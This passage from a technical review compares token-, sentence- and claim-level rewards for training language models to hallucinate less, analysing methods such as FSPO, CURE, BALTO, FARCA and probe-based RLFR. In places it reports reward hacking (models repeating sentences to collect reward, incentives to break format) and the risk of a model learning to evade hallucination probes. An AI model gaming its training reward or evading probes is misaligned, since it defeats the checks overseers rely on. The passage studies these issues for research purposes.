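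Wen and colleagues also used the same kinds of verdicts to compare one reward per response with one reward per sentence. They trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and evaluated the models on held-out questions, a second question set and biographies. The scores below are FActScores averaged over all three tests.

| Reward applied to | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Qwen biographies, correct and incorrect facts | Llama biographies, correct and incorrect facts |
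|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.8% | 63.9% | 20.9 and 23.1 | 17.7 and 12.5 |
| Whole response | 65.1% | 64.7% | 20.2 and 20.0 | 15.9 and 9.3 |
| Sentence | 65.5% | 66.9% | 19.7 and 18.4 | 17.1 and 10.8 |
| Statement | 66.8% | 68.6% | 17.5 and 15.5 | 17.3 and 11.0 |

On both models, average scores rose as the rewards became finer, with gaps of 1.7 and 3.9 points between the coarsest and the finest. This is more direct evidence for finer credit assignment than Wu and colleagues' question-answering comparison, because the source of the verdicts stays the same. But the differences are small, and two of the three test sets have only 256 and 191 questions.

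The two models improved in different ways. Qwen wrote less as the reward became finer, and the share of biography requests it answered fell from 73% before training to 59% with statement rewards, a drop that FActScore does not measure. On HotpotQA, Llama gave more correct facts per answer with statement rewards than with a response-level reward (6.2 compared with 3.6), but also more incorrect ones (2.1 compared with 1.4).

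Wen and colleagues also ran FactTune's DPO on Llama as a baseline. It averaged 64.5%, almost the same as RLFH with a response-level reward, so sampling fresh responses during training added little by itself in this experiment. The benefit of statement rewards could be larger under GRPO than under PPO, because PPO can vary the advantage within a response even when the only reward comes at the end.

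Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that judges itself could learn to approve its own errors, but they saw no sign of this in the scores. For Qwen, using a fixed copy of the starting model as the judge worked as well as letting the model under training judge itself. For Llama, self-judging worked slightly better than using any fixed judge.

### Changing the sign of the GRPO advantage

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, apply sentence verdicts to GRPO. Their method, FSPO, is for models that write out their reasoning before answering. A verifier called HHEM-2.1 compares each reasoning sentence $z_j$ with supplied evidence and gives it a score $R(z_j)$ of 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if neither. The reward for the response is 1 or 0 for the final answer, plus the average of the sentence scores. GRPO turns this into an advantage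 $A_i$ in the usual way, and FSPO then adjusts it sentence by sentence. The published rule has several cases, which reduce to

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}R(z_j)\,\lvert A_i\rvert & \text{if } R(z_j)\neq 0\\ A_i & \text{if } R(z_j)=0\end{cases}$$

A supported sentence gets a positive or zero update and a contradicted one a negative or zero update, whether the response as a whole is good or bad. The size of the update still comes from the whole response. In the earlier example of four biographies with advantages of +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8, a false sentence would get −1.6 in the first biography, 0 in the second and −0.8 in the other two. The strength of the correction depends on how far the whole response's reward is from the group average, which has nothing to do with the sentence.

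Li and Ng argue that their method helps a model stop giving a confidently wrong answer when every attempt gets an outcome reward of 0, which provides no gradient. The method helps only if the attempts differ in their reasoning. If the model writes the same response every time, $A_i$ and every adjusted advantage are 0.

In an ablation with Qwen2.5-7B, FSPO did better throughout training than GRPO with the answer reward alone, and better than GRPO with the same combined reward but no change of sign. The second comparison isolates the effect of the credit assignment. The tests were mathematics problems and HaluEval-QA, in which the model picks the correct answer from two options, so the result may not carry over to long factual writing.

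Always rewarding supported sentences may also encourage padding. FaithRL, a later step-level method from *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), measures how similar each reasoning sentence is to the text before it. This check detected reward hacking during training, where models were presumably repeating themselves to collect more reward. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) objects more broadly that methods such as FSPO and RLFH largely depend on external knowledge to detect errors.

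### A fixed cost for every claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, deal with padding by charging for each claim. Their method, CURE, trains a model to reason about a question and then list single claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A final step writes the answer from the claims whose confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. If $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward for a list of $N$ claims is

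$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-\epsilon)$$

with $\epsilon=0.6$ in the main experiments. A correct claim adds 0.4 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct is above 60%. Five correct claims earn 2.0. So do ten claims of which eight are correct, and twenty of which fourteen are correct. With $\epsilon=0$ an extra claim could never lower the reward. With $\epsilon=1$ it could never raise it, and in their tests that setting made the model conservative and reduced recall.

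A response gets −1 if it breaks the format or fails checks of relevance, verifiability and consistency with the reasoning. On hard questions, this gives the model an incentive to break the format, because a response with ten claims, only four of them correct, earns −2 and so scores lower than a malformed one.

Although the reward is a sum over claims, GRPO converts it into one advantage for the whole list, so a false claim in an above-average list still becomes more likely. Liu and Wang mask the confidence values and the reasoning about confidence, so those tokens do not receive the advantage. The mask is meant to keep training for accuracy from disturbing the calibration (the match between confidence and correctness) from an earlier stage, and it does not distinguish true claims from false ones.

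That earlier stage shows that a response-level signal is weak for a claim-level target. When Liu and Wang trained calibration and accuracy together with GRPO, about 95% of the confidence values rose above 0.9. Training calibration alone with GRPO didn't work well either, because the sampled responses contained different claims, which obscured the differences in calibration. They then used DPO on pairs with the same claims but different confidence values. On the FactBench questions, a correct claim received higher confidence than an incorrect one 60.2% of the time with GRPO and 64.8% with DPO.

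The calibration stage also accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of correct claims from 78.1% to 82.5% on FactBench and from 49.2% to 64.7% on biographies. The claim reward then added 1.9 points on FactBench and 1.2 on biographies. CURE's final scores are well above those of the Meta method that rewards precision, detail and relevance (84.4% against 77.1% on FactBench). The comparison is not exact, because CURE's model lists its own claims, while a separate tool extracts the baselines' claims.

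### How BALTO assigns credit

FSPO's updates still depend on a response-level advantage, and CURE gives all claims the same advantage. In BALTO, Li and colleagues drop the response-level advantage and compute a value for each token directly from the verdicts.

For each prompt, the model writes eight responses. The verifier, a larger model called Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts the checkable claims from each response and compares them with the reference document. When the verifier rejects a claim, it also copies the shortest piece of text that makes the claim wrong, such as a figure or a name. A matching program then finds that text in the response's original tokens. If the error cannot be isolated reliably, the whole claim counts as wrong.

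Let $N^-$ be the number of wrong tokens in a response and $N^+$ the number of tokens in supported claims. The advantage of a token is then

$$A_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{wrong token}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{token in a supported claim}\\ 0 & \text{any other token}\end{cases}$$

The last group contains connecting text and the correct words inside a false claim. If a response has no wrong tokens, all its advantages are 0. If it has wrong tokens but no supported claims, only the penalty applies. The update uses GRPO's clipped probability ratio and divides by the number of tokens in the first two groups.

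Suppose a response reads "Revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024, while net profit rose to 52 million dollars". The source gives a revenue decline of 8.2% but confirms the profit. The token counts below are illustrative.

| Part of the sentence | Tokens | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Revenue declined by" and "in 2024" | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| "11.4%" | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| "while" and the comma | 2 | 0 | 0 |
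| "net profit rose to 52 million dollars" | 10 | +0.5 | +5 |

The positive and negative advantages add up to zero. In a longer response with 5 wrong tokens and 200 supported ones, each supported token would get only +0.025. So a model can't increase its total positive credit by adding more true claims, and a fully correct response gets no credit for being long.

Li and colleagues describe this as moving probability from hallucinated to faithful content, but the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1 at each position separately. Making "11.4%" less likely therefore raises the probability of everything else the model might have written there, including other wrong figures. Making the profit claim more likely takes probability from the alternatives at that claim's own positions. Like Mask-DPO, the method discourages an error without showing the model the correct value.

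Unlike in GRPO, a response's advantages in BALTO don't depend on the other seven responses in its group. BALTO can learn from a group in which every response contains a hallucination, but it never directly reinforces a response without one, because a supported claim gets positive credit only when an error appears elsewhere in the same response.

### Results against response-level rewards

Li and colleagues tested BALTO on three sets of tasks with supplied documents: RAGTruth, the financial questions of FinLLM-Eval, and ConFiQA, where the supplied text deliberately contradicts known facts. They compared it with GRPO under two rewards, a binary reward for a response without hallucinations and a proportional reward equal to the share of correct claims. They also compared it with their version of FSPO, which starts from the proportional reward and flips signs claim by claim. All four methods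 use the same verifier, which also detected and corrected the hallucinations used to build the DPO pairs.

In these results, faithfulness is the share of responses with no hallucinated claim. Informativeness is the share of responses with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same prompt. The Q-Score is the product of faithfulness and informativeness. Each cell below gives faithfulness, then Q-Score, for Qwen3-8B.

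| Method | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.2, 68.2 | 40.4, 40.4 | 34.6, 34.6 |
| DPO | 72.8, 61.2 | 52.4, 6.1 | 41.4, 24.9 |
| GRPO, binary | 92.8, 86.8 | 89.8, 49.9 | 90.2, 35.3 |
| GRPO, proportional | 94.5, 90.0 | 92.0, 67.9 | 91.7, 46.9 |
| FSPO | 94.8, 92.2 | 73.1, 62.1 | 59.4, 48.7 |
| BALTO | 97.5, 93.8 | 98.4, 70.0 | 92.5, 53.6 |

BALTO has the highest faithfulness and Q-Score on all three. But most of the improvement in faithfulness doesn't require token-level credit, since proportional GRPO achieves 89% to 99% of BALTO's gain over the untrained model. The remaining difference can still matter in practice. On RAGTruth, 8.0% of responses contain a hallucination with proportional GRPO, compared with 1.6% with BALTO.

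On FinLLM-Eval, the difference in faithfulness is negligible. The published faithfulness and informativeness figures are all consistent with a test set of 133 questions, in which case the 0.8-point lead in faithfulness would amount to one response. The lead in Q-Score comes from informativeness, which is 57.9% against 51.1%, a difference of nine responses.

FSPO is less faithful than either form of GRPO on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, though more informative, so finer-grained credit does not by itself ensure fewer hallucinations. DPO does badly, with an informativeness of only 11.6% on RAGTruth, even though its pairs contrast a response with a corrected version of it, as did the pairs that helped in image descriptions. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues showed that training on pairs that share most of their text can make both responses less likely, but Li and colleagues did not test whether this caused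 DPO's poor results.

The same verifier guided the training and measured faithfulness, so independent checks are important. On ConFiQA, where a program compares answers with a key, BALTO reached 80.2% accuracy, against 74.4% for proportional GRPO and 66.4% for FSPO. On the MT-RAG benchmark, BALTO's answers overlapped most with the reference answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, BALTO again had the highest faithfulness and Q-Score on both datasets tested, although its Q-Score on FinLLM-Eval was only about one point above those of proportional GRPO and FSPO.

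### The smaller model

The results for Qwen3-4B are less favourable. These are its Q-Scores.

| Method | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.3 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| GRPO, binary | 94.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| GRPO, proportional | 81.7 | 47.4 | 34.1 |
| FSPO | 94.4 | 50.0 | 33.2 |
| BALTO | 95.2 | 53.3 | 37.3 |

On Li and colleagues' measure of overall quality, every trained version of this model scores below the untrained one on two of the three tasks, RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. BALTO's score fell the least, but on FinLLM-Eval it had 88.7% faithfulness and 42.1% informativeness.

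However, the measure favours the untrained model, whose own response is the reference, so its informativeness is 100% by construction. A second response sampled from that model would have at least as many claims as the first only a little more than half the time, depending on how often the two tied. If its informativeness were 60%, the untrained model's Q-Scores would be about 37 and 34, below BALTO's. The measure also counts false claims, so a model that removes one false claim and keeps everything else is scored as less informative. The table is therefore good evidence that binary GRPO makes this model say much less, but weak evidence that BALTO leaves it worse overall.

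A different model, DeepSeek-v3.2, compared pairs of answers without using the Q-Score. For Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval, it preferred proportional GRPO's answers to BALTO's in 57.7% of comparisons, although BALTO scored 10.5 points higher on faithfulness. With 133 questions, 57.7% is a little under two standard errors from an even split. In the other eleven comparisons across the two Qwen models, the baseline won less than half the time, though some were close, including FSPO at 46.6% and binary GRPO at 45.1%. The published formula counts a tie as zero for the baseline, so BALTO may not have won all the remaining comparisons.

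### What happens when the balance changes

The ablations with Qwen3-8B test whether the positive credit and the precise location of errors are necessary. The first table gives faithfulness, then Q-Score, for different advantages on supported tokens.

| Advantage of a supported token | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N^-/N^+$ (BALTO) | 97.5, 93.8 | 98.4, 70.0 | 92.5, 53.6 |
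| 0 | 91.3, 84.2 | 86.0, 55.0 | 78.2, 28.2 |
| 0.3 | 84.0, 78.3 | 56.0, 45.5 | 40.6, 25.3 |
| 1 | 76.3, 68.8 | 72.2, 64.8 | 49.6, 38.4 |

Training with penalties alone lowered informativeness on FinLLM-Eval from 57.9% to 36.1%, as one would expect if the model learned to say less. Adding a fixed credit of 1 for each supported token raised informativeness to 77.4%, but half the responses still contained a hallucination because the credit outweighed the penalties. In a response with 200 supported tokens and 5 wrong ones, the supported tokens contribute a total advantage of +200 and the wrong ones −5, so training mostly reinforces what the model already writes.

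A credit of 0.3 gave lower faithfulness than either 0 or 1 on two of the three datasets, so faithfulness did not change steadily with credit. Li and colleagues present the fixed values as a test of RLFH's reward design, but RLFH trains with PPO, which subtracts the reward predicted by a second network. If that network fully predicted the reward for a true statement, the statement would get an advantage near 0 rather than a constant positive one. The ablation shows that fixed credit fails when training doesn't subtract the expected reward.

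Other changes to the balance also lowered the Q-Score on FinLLM-Eval from 53.6. Halving the positive credit gave 38.0, and doubling it gave 48.8. Penalising every token of a false claim, instead of only the wrong tokens, gave 38.6 and lowered faithfulness to 82.4% and informativeness to 46.8%.

In the revenue example, penalizing the whole claim would penalize 12 tokens instead of 5, including the correct words "in 2024". If the balancing rule stayed in place, the credit for each of the ten supported tokens would also rise from 0.5 to 1.2. The drop may therefore reflect larger updates as well as updates in the wrong direction. Once the verifier has read the claim, finding the wrong tokens adds only an estimated 1% to the time of a training step.

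Proportional GRPO, which gives one reward for the whole response, scored 46.9 on the same test. The versions of BALTO with whole-claim penalties or halved credit scored lower, despite their finer labels. The advantage of token-level credit in these experiments therefore depends on both how exactly errors are located and how large the compensation is.

### Whether the theory explains the gains

Li and colleagues support the method with two theorems. One describes how the size of updates changes with the share $p$ of fully faithful responses. Under a binary reward, the expected GRPO update is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which approaches zero when almost every response fails. The penalty for a failed response, $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, grows as failures become rarer. In a group of eight, though, the largest possible penalty is $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, when one response fails and seven succeed.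 The theorem also doesn't cover the proportional reward, which can still give different scores to eight responses that all contain errors.

The other theorem concerns noise. For a response of $T$ tokens, let $\sigma_g^2$ be the variance of a single token's gradient. If all tokens have the same gradient covariance and their gradients are not negatively correlated on average, the variances of the two updates satisfy

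$$V_{\mathrm{GRPO}}\ge T\sigma_g^2,\qquad V_{\mathrm{BALTO}}\le 4\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[(N^-)^2\right]\sigma_g^2$$

BALTO's variance is therefore certain to be lower if $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2]<T$. The left side grows with the square of the number of wrong tokens, so the condition fails for long responses even when errors are a small share of the text. If wrong tokens always make up a share $\rho$ of the response, it requires

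$$T<\frac{1}{4\rho^2}$$

In Li and colleagues' pilot, an average of 2.77% of tokens were wrong, which puts the limit at about 326 tokens, about nine of them wrong. A response of 1,000 tokens would have about 28 wrong tokens, and the left side of the condition would be about 3,070. If the share of wrong tokens varies between responses, the limit is lower, because the average of the squared share exceeds the square of the average share. Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a small share of wrong tokens doesn't guarantee that the condition holds.

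BALTO can still have lower variance than GRPO when this condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the bound on BALTO's variance assumes the worst possible correlations between tokens. If the gradients were uncorrelated and half of the 1,000 tokens belonged to supported claims, BALTO's variance would be about $29\sigma_g^2$, compared with $1{,}000\sigma_g^2$ for GRPO. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee lower variance for long answers, but the measured gains in faithfulness don't depend on it.

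A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares noise without comparing signal. Multiplying every advantage by 0.1 would cut the variance by a factor of 100, but it would also shrink the useful part of the update by a factor of 10, leaving the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. The bounds also leave out clipping, division by length, and differences in the average gradient between types of response.

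Li and colleagues cite smaller gradients as support for the theorem. On RAGTruth, the average gradient norm was 0.020 with BALTO and between 0.145 and 0.214 with the other methods. Much of that difference could come from the size of the advantages. With 2.77% wrong tokens and half the text in supported claims, BALTO's average absolute advantage is about 0.11 per counted token, while GRPO's is usually close to 1. The learning curves are better evidence of efficiency, since BALTO's faithfulness rose faster early in training and ended higher on all three datasets.

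## Where fine-grained labels come from and what their errors cost

Mask-DPO, FSPO and BALTO all rely on other models to label each sentence or claim. When a label is wrong, a method that assigns credit precisely applies the wrong reward or penalty to the mislabeled words.

### From a response to labelled words

Labelling the tokens of a response usually takes four steps, and each step adds its own kind of error. The examples in the table use this response, in which only the year is wrong: "Ma was born in Paris in 1951. He plays the cello."

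| Step | Typical error | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Split the response into claims | The program skips the birth year, or takes "he" to be someone else | A false claim escapes, or a true one gets the wrong verdict |
| Find evidence | The search returns nothing about the birthplace | A true claim counts as unsupported |
| Judge each claim | The judge misreads the evidence | A true claim gets a penalty, or a false one gets a reward |
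| Map the verdict back to words | The program marks the whole sentence instead of the year | The penalty also falls on correct words |

Methods for supplied documents mostly avoid the second step. All of them are slower than checking the whole response at once, because they need several model calls per response.

The last step is hard because the splitting step often rewrites claims so that they make sense on their own. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has OpenAI's GPT-4o return the source words along with each claim, then uses rules to correct common errors. For instance, if a name occurs twice in a sentence, a pointer that moves from left to right stops a later claim from being matched to the earlier occurrence. During training, this method found a source span for about 98.3% of claims, though some of those spans may have been wrong.

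### A sentence annotator trained on its own labels

Sentence labels don't need the mapping step because each verdict already belongs to a fixed piece of text. The ANAH-v2 model, which labelled the sentences for Mask-DPO, was trained mostly on labels from its own earlier versions. In *ANAH-v2*, Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) started from *ANAH* (2024), a dataset of about 12,000 sentences from 4,300 answers. GPT-4 had proposed the labels for these sentences, and people had revised them.

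The annotator is InternLM2-7B, an open model fine-tuned to label a sentence in three turns. It first decides whether the sentence contains checkable facts, then extracts the relevant passages from a reference document, and finally compares the sentence with those passages. The first version labelled answers that 13 more models had given to the same questions. A second version, trained on the enlarged dataset, labelled answers on new topics, and the final version was trained on all the data collected. For each new sentence, the annotator produced several labels and the majority label was kept.

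| Annotator | Labelled sentences in the dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 12,188 | 84.9% |
| Second version | 209,241 | 88.2% |
| Final version | 822,520 | 89.6% |
| GPT-4 | | 87.0% |

The paper's introduction gives the final accuracy as 89.2%. The published accuracies for these four annotators are all consistent with a test set of 660 sentences. If that is its size, the final version labelled 17 more sentences correctly than GPT-4. The people who revised GPT-4's proposed labels tended to leave them unchanged, so the test labels should favour GPT-4, and accuracy on this test set is partly a measure of agreement with GPT-4.

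Training a model on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. Majority voting and not having the first version label all the new data seem to have limited this. Final accuracy was 86.4% when the first version labelled all the new data, and 86.7% without majority voting on the training data or at test time. Voting also contributed more than the three-turn format to the first version's lead over an earlier annotator trained on the same data, although Gu, Ji and colleagues credit the format. Without voting, the first version scored 81.7%, less than two points above the earlier annotator of the same size.

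At 89.6% accuracy per sentence, all the labels in a five-sentence answer are right about 58% of the time if errors are independent. Mask-DPO treats "contradictory" and "unverifiable" sentences alike, so labeling errors that confuse the two don't affect it.

On two other datasets, ANAH-v2 identified hallucinated answers with 81.5% accuracy (HaluEval, in English) and 94.4% accuracy (HalluQA, in Chinese). It had a reference document for every question, so these figures do not include errors in finding evidence.

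### Accuracy that depends on the domain

The choice of verifier can change the amount of label noise a great deal, even between models of similar size. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) compare verifiers on ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 claims with source documents. They report macro $F_1$, which combines precision and recall for each of the two verdicts and averages the results. Two models trained specifically for verification, ClearCheck-8B and MiniCheck-7B, score about 84 and 81. GPT-4o-mini scores 69.8, and Llama 3.1 8B without verification training scores 67.2. These scores are all from one dataset, and a verifier's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its score on another.

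They also retrained a 7-billion-parameter verifier several times on examples designed to target its weaknesses. Each of the three rounds that changed its parameters raised its score on HaluEval by 11 to 15 points and lowered its score on TruthfulQA by 10 to 14. The trade-off remained in the last round, which used almost four times as many examples as the one before. So a verifier that passes a check on financial documents could be much less reliable on medical ones, and its errors would carry over into training on medical questions.

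### A human check of BALTO's verifier

Li and colleagues had people check BALTO's labels on 90 samples, 30 from each of their three datasets. Precision is the share of the verifier's marks that were correct, and recall is the share of the items it should have marked that it did.

| Step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging claims as hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
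| Locating the wrong tokens | 94.6% | 89.8% |

They measured the last row only on claims that the verifier had correctly judged to be hallucinated, so the errors of the three steps compound. If the steps fail independently, about 74% of truly wrong tokens receive a penalty ($0.888\times0.924\times0.898$), and about 77% of the penalised tokens are truly wrong ($0.813\times0.946$). Judgment is the weakest step for precision, since nearly one in five claims the verifier rejected was faithful to the document.

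The verifier's precision also depends on how often the model hallucinates. Suppose 10% of the model's claims are hallucinated. The measured precision and recall then imply that the verifier wrongly rejects about 2.4% of faithful claims. If that rate stayed the same while training cut the share of hallucinated claims to 1%, only about 28% of rejected claims would be hallucinated, so most penalties would fall on faithful claims.

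This did not happen on RAGTruth, where the verifier flagged only 1.6% of the trained model's responses. Either the verifier made few false rejections on that dataset to begin with, or the model learned to avoid the true claims that the verifier wrongly rejects along with the false ones. The second possibility would help explain why the trained model often made fewer claims, and it would not show up in the faithfulness score.

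### Misses and false accusations

To see which errors matter more, Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels and retrained Qwen3-8B on the financial questions of FinLLM-Eval. They removed the penalty from a random 20% of the hallucinated tokens in one run and marked a random 20% of the faithful tokens as hallucinated in another. The Q-Score is again the product of faithfulness and informativeness.

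| Labels | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| 20% of hallucinated tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| 20% of faithful tokens falsely accused | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

At the same error rate, false positives (supported text labeled as hallucinated) did about four times as much harm as misses (hallucinations left unlabeled), but the two runs changed very different numbers of labels. In a 1,000-token response with the pilot study's average share of errors, about 28 tokens are hallucinated. If half the text belongs to supported claims, the run with misses removes about 6 correct penalties, while the run with false positives adds 100 wrong ones. Wrong penalties outnumber correct ones in that second run by more than three to one.

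The balancing rule makes this worse, because each new penalty also raises the credit for each remaining supported token, in this case from 0.06 to 0.32. By this count, a missed error did more harm than a wrongly flagged token, but wrong flags did more harm in total because faithful tokens far outnumber errors. A verifier for sparse errors therefore needs a very low false-positive rate. One that wrongly flagged 20% of faithful tokens would be far worse than the one in the human check.

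Random errors are also kinder to training than the errors of a real verifier. In the earlier ten-sentence example with a response-level reward, a true sentence had to appear about 36 times before its average gain equalled its statistical error. Suppose instead that each sentence has its own label, which pushes it up or down by 1 and is wrong at random with probability $e$. The required number of appearances is then

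$$n=\frac{4e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2}$$

which is only 0.56 when $e=0.1$. Even with a fairly unreliable verifier, then, a separate label is much less noisy than a shared one.

Real verifiers, however, tend to repeat their mistakes. If a verifier rejects a particular true claim every time, for example because its sources don't cover it, more samples won't correct the error. A response-level reward built from the same verdicts has the same bias. Fine-grained labels remove most of the noise in credit assignment, which leaves the verifier's consistent errors as the main limit on what the model can learn.

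### Trusting some verdicts more than others

FARCA tries to reduce the influence of bad verdicts by estimating how reliable each one is. It applies to models that reason before they answer, on questions that come with evidence. Its verifier, HHEM-2.1-Open, gives each claim in the reasoning a support score $h$ between 0 and 1, and the method rescales it to $r=2h-1$, so that it is negative for an unsupported claim. It then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and asks the verifier again, which gives a second score $r'$. If the verdict rested on that sentence, the score should change. The reliability weight $w$ and the advantage for the claim's tokens are

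$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{|r-r'|-0.16}{0.2}\right),\qquad \bar A=(1-w)\,A+w\,r\,|A|$$

where $A$ is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole response. The constant 0.16 was the median score change in a sample of the training data. With $w$ near 1, the claim's own verdict sets the direction of the update, much as in FSPO. With $w$ near 0, the tokens keep the response-level advantage.

For example, suppose a response with an advantage of +1 contains a claim with $r=-0.8$. If removing the key sentence changes the score to 0, the weight is 0.96 and the claim's tokens get an advantage of −0.73. If the score doesn't change, the weight is 0.31 and the tokens get +0.44, so training still makes the rejected claim more likely.

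In a pilot study, Xie and colleagues compared three verifiers with human judgements and found that verdicts were more accurate when removing the key evidence changed the score more. But this measure gives a low weight to correct verdicts on fabrications. If a model invents a detail that appears nowhere in the evidence, no sentence is responsible for the rejection, so removing one changes the score little. A correct verdict on a true claim also gets a low weight when two sentences each support the claim, because either is enough without the other.

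The adjustment was moderate. The average weight during training was 0.51, and the adjustment reversed the sign of the advantage for 10.7% of the claims' text spans. The table averages scores on four hallucination tests, SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval-QA.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| GRPO, rewards for answer and format only | 23.2 | 18.0 |
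| FSPO | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| FaithRL | 23.6 | 18.4 |
| FARCA | 25.4 | 20.6 |

Ordinary answer rewards produced most of the improvement over the untrained models, and FARCA added another 2 to 2.5 points. FSPO did worse than answer rewards alone on both models, which is another sign that finer-grained credit doesn't help by itself.

FARCA also scored higher than the same GRPO baseline on mathematics, with 63.2% against 53.2% on MATH-500 for Qwen. This gain is hard to attribute to factual credit, since training used standard GRPO on the mathematics problems. Some other difference between the runs may have contributed, and it could have affected the hallucination scores too.

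The ablations are more informative because they keep the rest of the setup fixed. Spreading credit over whole sentences lowered Qwen's average from 25.4 to 24.4, as did treating every verdict as fully reliable. Replacing the continuous score with a true-or-false verdict lowered it to 24.9. Placing credit precisely and judging how reliable each verdict is therefore mattered about equally, though a one-point difference is small. All four tests use short questions, so they provide little evidence about long factual answers.

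### Labels from a model's own activations

Checking claims with web searches is expensive at the scale of reinforcement learning. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replace most of this checking with probes, which are small networks that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Their method, RLFR, builds on evidence that these activations contain information about whether a statement is true, even when the model's text expresses no doubt.

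The probes still need labels from another source. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, wrote about 77,000 long answers, from which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly five million checkable items. Gemini then checked each item twice with web search and labeled 65.5% supported and 22.9% unsupported. The remaining 11.6% lacked enough information or received conflicting verdicts.

One probe learned to mark where each claim begins and ends, and a second to estimate how likely the claim is to be hallucinated. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the model is given the claim in a separate context, chooses whether to maintain, correct or retract it, and writes a short passage that carries out the choice. A third probe grades the corrections and a fourth grades the retractions. The original model, not the one in training, checks the passages for legibility and substance, and these checks can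 reduce or cancel the reward.

Training updates the model on these passages, which average about 180 tokens. It uses the original answer only as context, so it never directly lowers the probability of the original false claim. Each passage gets a single reward and concerns a single claim, so RLFR can assign credit to individual claims without labelling tokens.

Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. At 32,768 passages per step, that is about 0.04 cents per passage with the probes and 3.5 cents with Gemini. Neither figure includes the earlier cost of having Gemini label the millions of items that the probes needed.

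### What the 58% reduction consists of

The headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations compared with the original model, comes from a system in which the probes keep running while the trained model writes. At each doubtful claim, the model drafts 32 passages, the probes help pick one, and the system inserts it into the answer before the model continues. The counts below are averages over three runs.

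| | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| With corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting the claims it put right | 7.4 | 13 |

The trained model alone accounts for only 10 points. Training never targeted the original answers, so this improvement must be a side effect of practising corrections. It did not come from making fewer claims, since the number of checkable claims per answer barely changed, from 63.6 to 63.4.

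The inserted corrections account for the 35 points by reducing unsupported claims in the text that follows, perhaps because the model has become more cautious. The last 13 points are the direct effect of the corrections: the false claims the model fixed or properly withdrew, minus the true claims it wrongly changed.

Much of this reduction does not require reinforcement learning. When each model drafts only one passage, the reduction calculated from the published counts is about 31% for the original model with the same probes and inserted corrections, and about 57% for the trained model. Supervised fine-tuning on the graded examples gave a 39% reduction, measured in a single run.

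With inserted corrections, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were hallucinated, but the probes caught only 56% of all hallucinations. Their precision was about the same as that of BALTO's verifier and their recall was much lower, though the two tests used different tasks.

The trained model almost never kept true claims that the probes still wrongly flagged, whereas the original model kept 29% to 44% of them. This is because the reward gives no credit for maintaining a claim, even a correct one. The result is about one unnecessary correction or retraction per answer.

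In one answer, the model discussed *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, then withdrew its statements on the grounds that it knew of no such case. It kept contradicting itself for the rest of the answer. Prasad and colleagues found derailments like this in about 3% of answers.

### Training against a probe

A probe that detects hallucinations well may stop working once a model is trained to score well on it. The model could learn to write passages that score highly for the wrong reasons, or its activations could change so that the probe no longer detects doubt. RLFR prevents the second problem during training by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's passages. The trained model can therefore influence the score only through its text, and the legibility and substance checks limit how strange that text can become.

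Several tests suggest that this was enough for the 360 steps of training. By the ratings of Gemini, which did not supply the training reward, the share of successful corrections rose over the run. Selecting passages with the probes worked equally well on the activations of the original and the trained model, so training had not degraded the signal. In 1,000 blind comparisons of answers without inserted corrections, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, which shows no sign of a loss in general quality.

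Gemini graded the evaluation and also labeled the probes' training data, using the same prompts and tools. If it consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes learn the same mistake and the evaluation cannot reveal it. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand. They also acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

Asking the model to rate its own drafts worked less well than using the probes. When the untrained model drafted 256 passages for each hallucination, the draft that the probes selected resolved the problem 34% of the time. Selecting by the model's own ratings from 1 to 10 resolved it 22% of the time, and a single draft did so 17% of the time. In an earlier version of the project, a model hallucinated more after being trained on such ratings.

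## Whether an all-or-nothing reward on the whole response does better

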